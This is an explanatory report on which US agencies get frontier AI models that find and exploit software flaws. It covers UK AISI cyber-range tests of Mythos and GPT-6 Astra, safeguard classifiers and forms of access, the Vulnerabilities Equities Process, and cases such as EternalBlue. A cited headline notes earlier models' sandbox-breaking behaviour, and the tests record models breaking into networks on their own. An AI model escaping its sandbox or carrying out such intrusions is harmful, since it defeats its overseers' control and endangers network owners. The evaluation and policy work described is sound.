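# How governments decide which agencies get AI models that can hack

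## What is being shared out, and among which agencies?

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. In 2026 the strongest became able to find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, with little or no human help. Several parts of a government want this ability. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers to read what is there, armed forces break in to disrupt them, police search suspects' machines, and other officials defend public networks against intruders. The same model can help all of them, but it can also help criminals, so the companies that build such models hold back the strongest versions. A government then has to decide which of its agencies get them, how early, and with which abilities switched on.

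The models that matter most come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, keeps its strongest cyber models in a restricted line called Mythos. It released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber danger.

### From flaw to fix

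Most software flaws are ordinary mistakes. Suppose offices send each other files through a program called Ferry. When a visitor sends a file, Ferry sets aside memory for a file name of up to 256 characters, but its programmers forgot to check for longer names. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where Ferry keeps the address of the next instruction it will run.

A person or a model can find this flaw by reading the code and noticing the missing check, or by feeding Ferry many malformed files until it crashes and then working out why. Security people call the flaw a zero-day as long as Ferry's maker does not know about it and so has no fix.

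Many crashes can't be used to attack a system, so the next step is to write an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to break into or damage a system. For Ferry, that would be a file name built so that the spilled characters send the program to instructions the visitor chose, which gives a stranger control of the server without a password. Modern computers have protections against this trick, so the exploit writer often needs a second flaw to get round them. That work has traditionally required a good deal of scarce human skill.

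Ferry's maker then adds the missing check, makes sure that nothing else has broken, and releases a new version. Every office that runs Ferry has to install it, which can take months. Once the new version is out, an attacker can compare it with the old one to see where the hole was.

An attacker needs only the finding and the exploit. A defender needs those as well, and for respectable reasons: a working exploit convinces a busy maker that the report is real, shows how urgent it is, and afterwards serves as a test of whether the repair holds. That is why people in the field call the skill dual-use, useful for attack and defence alike. A model that is good at finding and exploiting does nearly all of the attacker's job. For the defender it does the early part, and the installing still waits on thousands of people with other things to do. (The defender has one large compensation, which is that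 a fix, once everyone has it, ruins the flaw for every attacker at once.)

The models do have defensive uses. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent 2026 using successive Claude models to look for bugs in its own software. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

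### What the tests measured

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside Britain's science department. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in to retrieve it. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

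Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

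AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

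In May, soon after that failure, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

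Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June, including the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If anything, this gives a government deciding who gets access more reason to worry, because a skill is harder to ration when two companies can supply it, though it can also be read as a reason to worry less about Mythos itself.

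By the autumn OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test it on real systems, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 34 (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that AISI spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review its design. Earlier AISI networks had a weak path built in for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) wrote in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a route that nobody had planted.

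Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, described Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for intruders. The model started with a computer that had standard hacking tools, a network connection and no login. Its instructions stated only its goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research network.

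GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in tests on its earlier networks.

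The result closely matches OpenAI's definition of "Critical". A model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second ability, and AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating.

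It is less clear how far this result applies to a real ministry. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models worked. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, which matters because the task ends with stealing a password. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use. It also had no forgotten old equipment, which would presumably have made the attack easier. Some of these conditions make the models look more capable than they are and others may not, but the jump from a weakly defended network in April to a hardened one in December is too large for the router mistake to explain.

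Mythos 5.2 has no Zero Energy score because AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models and leaves other companies' for later. Anthropic instead tested whether Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 1,829 software flaws that other people had already found and published. It found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The public figures don't show which model an agency would prefer, because those for Mythos 5.2 are mostly about finding flaws and those for GPT-6.2 Astra are about breaking in.

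Price is no obstacle, since almost any public body could pay $168. But it needs permission to use a model as AISI tested it, with the cyber safeguards off, and most users never get access to that version.

### Four forms of access

Officials or journalists who report that an agency "has access" to a model may mean any of four quite different things. The flaw in Ferry illustrates the differences.

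The most an agency can get is the model itself, without the safeguards that block hacking. In Anthropic's case this is Mythos. The company has supplied it through Project Glasswing, a programme begun in April 2026 for chosen organisations that use it for defence, and through a Cyber Verification Program to which organisations apply. An agency with Mythos could use it to find the missing check in Ferry, write a working exploit, test the exploit on a copy of the agency's own network and confirm that a repair stops it. The next day it could do the same with its payroll system, or with software that no other organisation runs. The agency chooses the target, which could be a foreign ministry that uses Ferry, if the agency's lawyers agree.

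An agency may instead get a version with safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, comes with classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and block dangerous ones. If a user asks for exploit writing or penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to see whether it holds), the classifiers block the request and an older, weaker model answers instead. With Fable, the agency's programmers might well learn of the missing check in Ferry during an ordinary code review and could get help repairing it, but they could not get Fable to prove that the flaw lets a stranger in.

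Developers also change which requests their models block. Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early testing than the version before it, and Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong. GPT-6 Astra is trained so that OpenAI can make it refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An agency that relies on a safeguarded version can therefore use only the abilities that the company's current settings allow, and it may not find out what those are until a request fails.

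An agency may receive only the model's findings, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. A product called Claude Security works roughly this way. It scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they are outside the verification programme.

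For Ferry, this could mean a message with the version number, the faulty line and a suggested repair. A defender can then patch Ferry or disconnect it, and warn everyone else who runs it. But the agency learns only about software that somebody has scanned, and if another body chooses what to scan, the strange old payroll system may never be included.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for patches and alerts. It is weaker for a bare list of unrepaired flaws, because the harm such a list can do depends on who reads it. A small department could not use the faulty line in Ferry to attack anyone, but an intelligence agency with its own exploit writers might need little more than that line to do so.

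A briefing is the last option and the easiest to provide. The agency's leaders learn that models can now find flaws of this sort in file-transfer software, and perhaps how quickly. They still don't know that the problem is in the file names, but they can shorten the deadlines for installing updates, move money, or take Ferry off the open internet as a precaution.

### Who may break in, and who may only defend

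The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by police and intelligence agencies, but the exemption does not itself authorise that work. Each agency needs a separate legal basis, and some agencies have far broader authority than others.

The National Security Agency (NSA) has the broadest claim of the spy agencies. It intercepts foreign communications, mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. That order covers breaking into a foreign ministry's server to copy the mail. If the target is a person inside the United States, the government generally needs an order from a special surveillance court. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, also defends "national security systems", roughly the classified and military networks.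 It would have a use for the flaw in Ferry in both spying and defense. Its director also determines, under Executive Order 14409, which frontier models are strong enough at hacking to need special handling.

Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, may go beyond collecting intelligence to disrupt or destroy targets. It operates under Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, while intelligence work falls under Title 50. The early stages of the two kinds of operation are often identical. An NSA operator who enters a foreign air-defence network to listen and a Cyber Command operator who enters to shut it down might use the same flaw and the same exploit, and differ only in the final command. But the operations have different rules for who approves them and which members of Congress hear about them. Intelligence work is reported to the intelligence committees,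 and a covert action, in which the American role is meant to stay hidden, needs a written finding from the president. In 2018 Congress affirmed that the military may conduct clandestine cyber operations and classed them as traditional military activity, which keeps them outside the covert-action rules. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of sensitive ones within 48 hours. The same general leads Cyber Command and the NSA, and both have their headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland, so a model given to one is within easy reach of the other, whatever the rules on sharing allow.

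Police hack too, usually with a judge's warrant. Since a 2016 change to the federal rules of criminal procedure, a judge can let the FBI search computers remotely when a suspect has hidden their location, or when the case concerns hijacked machines spread over many districts. The FBI can also use this power to protect computers, as in 2021, when a court let it enter hundreds of privately owned American mail servers and delete back doors that hackers had left there, in most cases before the owners knew about it. The FBI is also the main agency for catching foreign spies inside the country, so it is partly an intelligence agency.

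The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may only defend. It protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals, water systems and other critical infrastructure. It can hunt for intruders on the federal civilian networks without asking each department first, and the government can make those departments patch Ferry by a certain date through binding directives, which CISA drafts and oversees. CISA's red teams break into systems to find weaknesses, but only with authority over the network or the owner's consent. CISA can mostly only advise private hospitals and water companies, and it has no authority to enter foreign computers.

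Model testers need no such power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, examines frontier models, much as AISI does in Britain, and it can run its attacks on networks built for the purpose. It does need the model with the safeguards off, because otherwise it would be testing the safeguards instead of the model's abilities. A small research office that doesn't defend a network or spy on anyone may therefore have a better claim to the full model than a department that holds millions of people's tax records.

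Those ordinary departments make up most of the government. Departments such as Treasury and Veterans Affairs run their own networks, and a 2014 law makes the head of each one responsible for keeping them safe. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), steer how the departments use technology. A department may attack only its own systems to test them, and it did not write most of the software it depends on. If Veterans Affairs had the full model and found the hole in Ferry, it could prove the danger, but it would then have to switch Ferry off or wait for the maker to send a new version.

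## How did US agencies share secret software flaws before AI?

Before AI models could find flaws by the thousand, US agencies argued over them one at a time. Since 2010, they have used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell a software maker about a zero-day or keep it secret for use. In Washington, an "equity" is an agency's stake in a decision. If the NSA keeps the flaw in Ferry secret so that it can read a foreign ministry's files, every American office that runs Ferry also remains vulnerable.

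The process stayed secret until 2014. That year, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption code that many websites used, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, denied the report. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and that the process favored disclosure. The office did not mention that the agencies had failed to follow that process between 2010 and 2013, as the newsletter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said the NSA reviewed its own finds in those years but did not bring them to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security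 policy.

A lawsuit made the original charter public in 2016. Later that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking top-secret NSA attack tools. Demands for openness followed, and the Trump administration responded by publishing a new charter in November 2017, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

### How a flaw reaches the board

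The new charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), requires every federal agency and its contractors to submit any flaw they learn of that is newly discovered and not publicly known.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the missing check in Ferry. The NSA must notify the process's secretariat as soon as practicable. It has to describe the flaw, name the affected products and recommend either disclosure or "restriction", which means keeping the flaw secret. The charter doesn't set a number of days for this step, and the process doesn't start until the NSA gives notice.

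The secretariat then has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency that claims a stake has five business days to agree with the NSA's recommendation or object to it. If one objects, specialists from both sides have seven business days to discuss it. If they still disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly or sooner in an emergency. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency with a stake can contest the result, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council.

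If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA should tell Ferry's maker within seven business days where possible, then check whether the maker acts. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to review that decision at least once a year. It should also reconsider if the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

The board also has options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell allied governments in secret, or share protective advice without revealing the flaw.

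An annex to the charter lists what members should weigh. For defence, they should consider how many people use Ferry, how much those people rely on it, what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw, and how likely others are to find or acquire it. They should also ask whether the maker would produce a fix and whether enough users would install it. When considering use of the flaw, they should ask what it could yield in intelligence, military operations or criminal evidence, whether they could get the same benefit another way, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or method. They should also weigh the damage to relations with industry and foreign governments if the American role became known.

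The charter has no formula for weighing these factors, but disclosure is the default unless an agency can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the government can judge the risk well. She told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to do so, because other companies build their code into medical devices and bank machines that the makers have no list of.

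### Who sits on the board

The board has ten permanent members. The charter does not divide them into camps, so the last column of this table is based on what each agency does.

| Member | Units that the charter names | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | None | Defence of civilian agencies |
| Treasury | None | Defence, above all of banks |
| Commerce | None | Defence, and the software industry |
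| Energy | None | Defence, above all of the power grid |
| Homeland Security | A cyber defence centre, since absorbed into CISA, and the Secret Service | Defence, though the Secret Service investigates crimes |
| State | None | Mixed: diplomacy and its own networks |
| Defense | NSA, Cyber Command and the Cyber Crime Center | Both, with a strong interest in use |
| Justice | FBI and a joint task force on cyber investigations | Mostly use |
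| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | A centre that protects the spy agencies' networks | Mostly use |
| Central Intelligence Agency | None | Use |

Defensive agencies are fairly well represented by number, but an agency joins a case only if it claims a stake in it. The agency that wants to keep a flaw secret will often be the one that found it and understands it best. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who has pressed for more openness, complained to Zero Day that the public can't tell how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

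Some large users of software, including Veterans Affairs and the health department, have no permanent seat. The charter lets other agencies take part when they can show a stake in a particular flaw, but a department that doesn't know about the flaw in Ferry would struggle to ask to take part.

The NSA runs the secretariat, which receives submissions, alerts members, arranges discussions and keeps records. A White House official directs the overall process. Running the secretariat gives the NSA no extra vote, and the agency's defensive staff are also represented on the board. Still, the other members learn of flaws through an agency that routinely hunts for them itself.

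Rob Joyce, the White House official in charge in 2017, had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. In a post published with the charter, he argued that the government should keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). He thought weighing the risks was a vital government responsibility. This is the best general case for having a process, since agencies could not watch hostile spies if they had to disclose every flaw, and the public would be left exposed for the agencies' convenience if they never disclosed any.

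### What never reaches the board

The process does not cover badly configured machines or devices designed without security, because neither counts as a flaw in the software. For flaws found during open, unclassified research with federal funding, agencies only have to notify the secretariat.

The exemption for partner agreements matters more. An agency that has promised a foreign government or a private seller not to reveal a flaw can withhold the flaw from the board. It must still report the flaw to the board's chair, and the members learn how many flaws each agency has withheld this way, according to Zero Day.

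The exemption is perverse because it lets the more dangerous flaws escape review. A seller has the most reason to insist on secrecy when it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers, and such a flaw is more dangerous to leave open than one that only the NSA knows about.

### What the published figures leave out

Officials have said for years that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. In 2015, the NSA put the figure at 91% for flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. These figures don't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were or how long agencies waited to disclose the others, and they exclude flaws covered by the exemptions. An agency could exploit a flaw for four years, disclose it in the fifth, and still count it as disclosed.

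In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public, according to the only official count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The board was reviewing 29 of them for the first time. It had reviewed the other ten in earlier years, which means members had chosen to keep them secret and later changed their minds. The appendix doesn't give the total number of flaws the board reviewed or the number it kept secret.

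If the 90% claim held for the new submissions that year, the board would have kept about three of them secret. That is consistent with an estimate by Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University. He concluded from interviews, public documents and budget figures that the NSA's stockpile was probably in the dozens. When he asked an audience of hackers in 2016 to guess the number, most said hundreds, Fortune (2016) reported. The stockpile may therefore be smaller than its critics fear, but the figure of three depends on the government's own claim, Healey's estimate is ten years old, and there could be any number of flaws bought under secrecy agreements.

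The law also requires the government to publish how many of the disclosed flaws the makers then fixed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that the spy agencies do not collect this information, which is odd because, under the charter, the agency that reports a flaw should check on the maker's progress. Without that number, it is impossible to tell how many of the 39 disclosures made anyone safer.

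There should be a report for every year since 2018, but by early 2025 only the 2023 report had come out. Congress has written the reporting duty into law but not the process itself, so a president can change the rules as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. It could give an intruder control of a machine without a password. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had gathered extraordinary intelligence with it. That puts its first use in 2012 or earlier, when the agencies were not yet following the equities process. If anyone weighed the danger to Windows users then, it was probably only the NSA.

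Then the Shadow Brokers got hold of EternalBlue. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the exploit in April. On 12 May, North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a program that scrambled a computer's files, demanded a ransom and used EternalBlue to spread by itself to other unpatched machines. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which the White House later blamed for billions of dollars of damage.

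Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, argued that the NSA had not built a tool for holding data to ransom, and that criminals or a foreign state had put the exploit into a weapon of their own. Defenders of the agency could add that a fix had been available for two months. These points are true, but they don't explain why the NSA kept the flaw secret for five years. The warning came when the agency had lost control of the tool, or feared that it had, and two months was too little time for many hospitals to install the fix.

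The Washington Times (2017) linked that November's new charter to this loss of classified tools and the attacks that followed. The charter strengthened the default in favour of disclosure, but it let an agency keep a flaw secret indefinitely as long as the board kept agreeing.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, a locked iPhone 5c, and obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without limit. Apple refused and challenged the order in court. In March 2016, a day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way to get into the phone. A week later it had opened the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said this cost $900,000.

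Apple did not know how to fix whatever the seller had found, so it seemed a natural case for the equities process, but the FBI never submitted it. Amy Hess, who ran the bureau's science and technology branch, said the FBI had bought the use of the method without the rights to its technical details, and so did not know enough about any underlying flaw for a meaningful review. FBI director James Comey added that the method worked only on a narrow range of older phones.

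Hess's account of the contract may well be accurate, but the FBI had agreed to its terms. If an agency can skip the board because it doesn't know how a flaw works, it can keep a flaw out of the process by paying for the result and declining the explanation. However, the seller might have charged much more for the details or refused to share them, and investigators of 14 deaths would have had trouble justifying a wait.

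The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI's own units had also shared poorly with each other. The unit trying to open the phone did not ask the unit that builds hacking tools for national security cases for help until late in the effort. The head of that unit knew a company that was already most of the way to a solution. The two units were in the same division, but some staff believed in a strict separation between tools for national security and tools for criminal cases.

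### The Kaseya key

The third failure was the FBI's delay in releasing a key that could unlock files scrambled in a cyberattack. On 2 July 2021 a Russian-speaking criminal gang called REvil attacked through Kaseya, a company whose software lets technology firms manage their clients' computers. The gang scrambled the files of up to 1,500 businesses, and a Swedish supermarket chain had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. The FBI got into the gang's servers and obtained the key, but held it for nearly three weeks.

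The FBI delayed sharing the decryption key because releasing it would have revealed a planned operation to disrupt the REvil gang. Other agencies agreed to the delay. REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, before the FBI had acted, and Kaseya received the key on 21 July. By then some victims had rebuilt their systems.

Christopher Wray, the FBI's director at the time, told a Senate committee that the agencies made such decisions as a group and that operations with the greatest effect take time. He also said turning a key into a tool that victims can safely use takes testing and engineering. The point about timing has some merit. The operation might have spared the gang's next victims if it had worked, and an international effort did knock REvil offline that October. The engineering point is weaker. The Washington Post reported that the security firm Emsisoft needed about ten minutes to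 extract the key and build a new tool with it.

The equities process did not apply because it covers software flaws, not decryption keys. The agencies consulted each other, but they had no deadline, no presumption in favour of the victims and no duty to report the result. The public learned of the delay from journalists.

### What happens when a model finds them

The government has shown no public sign of having adapted the process to flaws found by AI in bulk. The White House order that set up special handling for the strongest models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the process. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argued in September that the government must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because many more will be found. The administration could have changed the process in secret after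 telling the intelligence committees.

The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse, alongside the existing process, to find and check software flaws and coordinate their repair. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened at the Treasury in July. Engineers from government and industry sort the flaws there and work on fixes, and officials were still building a way to share the details without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for people who report security flaws, had correctly objected in June that the order had no rules for getting a model's findings to defenders. Gold Eagle is at least the start of a way to do that.

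It is unclear how Gold Eagle and the equities process fit together. The NSA takes part in both, and the order contains no rule on whether the agency may withhold or exploit a flaw it sees at the clearinghouse. On a plain reading of the charter, a flaw that government staff find there with a model should go through the equities process, because it is new and not publicly known. But sending every such flaw to ten agencies would defeat the purpose of a clearinghouse meant to work at machine speed.

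Mythos Preview has found far more flaws in single products than the 39 that the whole US government disclosed in 2023. In April 2026 alone, it found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, according to a ProPublica investigation that Techdirt republished. Mozilla counted 271 zero-days that Mythos had found in Firefox, as the security blog Schneier on Security noted. The board didn't need to consider these bugs because the companies were searching their own code, but an agency with the same model could search anyone's code.

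If agencies submitted 2,000 flaws a year, a modest number by the standard of those two products, each member would have to judge about eight new ones every working day and answer within five working days. If members disagreed over one in ten, the board would face about 17 disputes at each monthly meeting. If the board kept one in ten secret, 200 old cases would come back for review the next year, and more the year after.

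Disclosing the other 1,800 would also be difficult. By 22 May Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws that Mythos found in other people's software, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down, *Policy Pulse* reported. That month 35 members of the House asked the national cyber director to prepare for a large increase in disclosures, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Plead for AI Vulnerability Disclosure Plan*. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bob Latta, they warned that checking and patching might not keep up with discovery. An agency that meets its seven-day deadline may only be adding to a maintainer's backlog of unrepaired flaws, which hackers would have reason to steal.

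Judging flaws one at a time has another weakness, because an exploit often needs two of them, as Ferry's might. A board that reviews the two in different months could rate each as tolerable, even though a model with access to both could use them together to break in.

Volume helps the defenders' argument in one respect, because an agency loses less by disclosing a flaw that a model can replace within days than one that took an expert six months to find. The government could disclose machine-found flaws by default and make agencies argue for each exception, which would leave the board with a manageable list.

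That would still leave the gap at the start of the process. An agency with a strong model has less need to stockpile flaws. It could have the model find one when a target comes up, use it the same week, and submit it afterwards as soon as practicable. The process also covers only the flaws, and nothing in the charter gives the board a say in which agencies hold the model that finds them.

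## Which US agencies were given hacking tools before AI, and which were kept out?

Before AI, no single board decided which agencies should have hacking tools. The equities process dealt with individual software flaws, and agencies got working tools by building, borrowing or buying them. The NSA built its own, and Cyber Command borrowed from the NSA. The Department of Homeland Security, which defends civilian networks through what is now CISA, received some of what the NSA had learned about foreign hackers. Police and immigration agencies bought some of their tools from private companies.

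### One general for two agencies

Defence secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. In his memo, *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (Department of Defense, 2009), he said he would recommend that the NSA's director lead it. President Obama agreed, and General Keith Alexander held both jobs from 2010.

The Pentagon wanted Cyber Command to draw on the NSA's existing capabilities, according to *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. One person leads both organizations, an arrangement that officials call the "dual hat" and originally meant to be temporary, as Perez reported for MeriTalk. The two share hacking tools, footholds inside foreign networks, staging servers and staff. Nearly all of this support flows from the NSA to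 Cyber Command, according to Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?*.

Pentagon officials told GAO that the dual hat improved coordination, sped up decisions and saved resources. For example, the NSA may be listening inside a foreign air-defence network that Cyber Command wants to shut down. The general who leads both can quickly decide which matters more, whereas two separate leaders would have to agree or take the dispute to the defence secretary.

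The officials also listed drawbacks. Cyber Command's requests might crowd out those of other military commands that rely on the NSA, and the combined job might be too big for one person. They also feared that the NSA's tools were more likely to be exposed. A spying tool is useful only while the target doesn't notice it, but the target will notice if the tool is used to shut down a radar. Investigators may then find the tool, fix the flaw it exploits and look for the same tool elsewhere. Nextgov's *GAO* (2017) connected this worry to the Shadow Brokers leak and WannaCry. That episode shows how much harm exposure can do, but nobody has shown publicly that the dual hat caused the leak.

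GAO's evidence was mostly opinion. It sent questionnaires to 25 parts of the Pentagon and got full answers on the dual hat from 14, including Cyber Command itself. It did not survey the civilian agencies that would have to repair the damage from a leaked tool.

Cyber Command did not always get what it wanted, even though it shared a leader with the National Security Agency. Ash Carter, defence secretary until January 2017, later complained that the command had produced few effective weapons against Islamic State. He added that intelligence agencies tended to delay or resist the use of those it did produce, because they feared losing their sources.

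Cyber Command and the NSA share a leader, and Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has the systems and tools to operate alone. In 2025 the Trump administration considered a split but dropped the idea. Senior officials believed that ending the arrangement would take up to three years and reassembling the two organisations another three, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Supporters of a split complained that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, and some disliked having a uniformed officer run the world's largest spy agency. General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, replied that each organisation did its job better under a shared leader than it could alone.

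Caine may be right, but the case for the dual hat has become partly circular. Cyber Command can't leave because it depends on the NSA's tools, and having access to them has given it less reason to build its own. In March 2026 the Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd, an Army general with a limited cyber background, to lead both organisations (DefenseScoop, 2026). Rudd began reorganising the NSA that September, with one of its five new centres devoted to AI. Matishak (2026) wrote in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear how this would affect the NSA's tie to Cyber Command.

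### Who could approve an attack

Cyber Command also needed permission to use the tools it borrowed. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, which stayed secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it the next year. The directive required the president to specifically approve any cyber operation reasonably likely to have significant consequences, including deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Other departments could object through National Security Council committees.

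The directive mostly left spying under older rules, so the NSA could copy a foreign ministry's files with much less discussion than Cyber Command needed to delete them, even if both used the same security flaw in Ferry.

In 2016 Cyber Command planned to wipe Islamic State propaganda from servers, some of them in allied countries. The Washington Post later reported that US agencies argued over whether to warn those countries first. Military officers thought such arguments could make them miss a target, while diplomats saw them as their only chance to object before the Pentagon broke into a computer in an allied country such as Germany.

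President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. Its text is classified, and members of Congress spent more than a year asking to read it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the memorandum let the president delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. During the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online.

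The 2018 memorandum gave the Pentagon more freedom to use the hacking tools it already had, but gave no agency new ones. It probably also gave the State Department and Homeland Security less chance to stop an operation that might provoke retaliation, though how much less is hard to judge without the text. According to press reports, the Biden administration revised the memorandum in 2022 to give the State Department more of a say, but kept most of the Pentagon's freedom.

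### What the civilian defenders received

Homeland Security began monitoring the internet traffic of civilian agencies in 2004 with a system called EINSTEIN. The first version recorded which computers were communicating. EINSTEIN 2 followed in 2008. It compared traffic with "signatures" (patterns that mark a known attack) and raised an alarm when it found a match. EINSTEIN 3 was designed to block attacks before they arrived.

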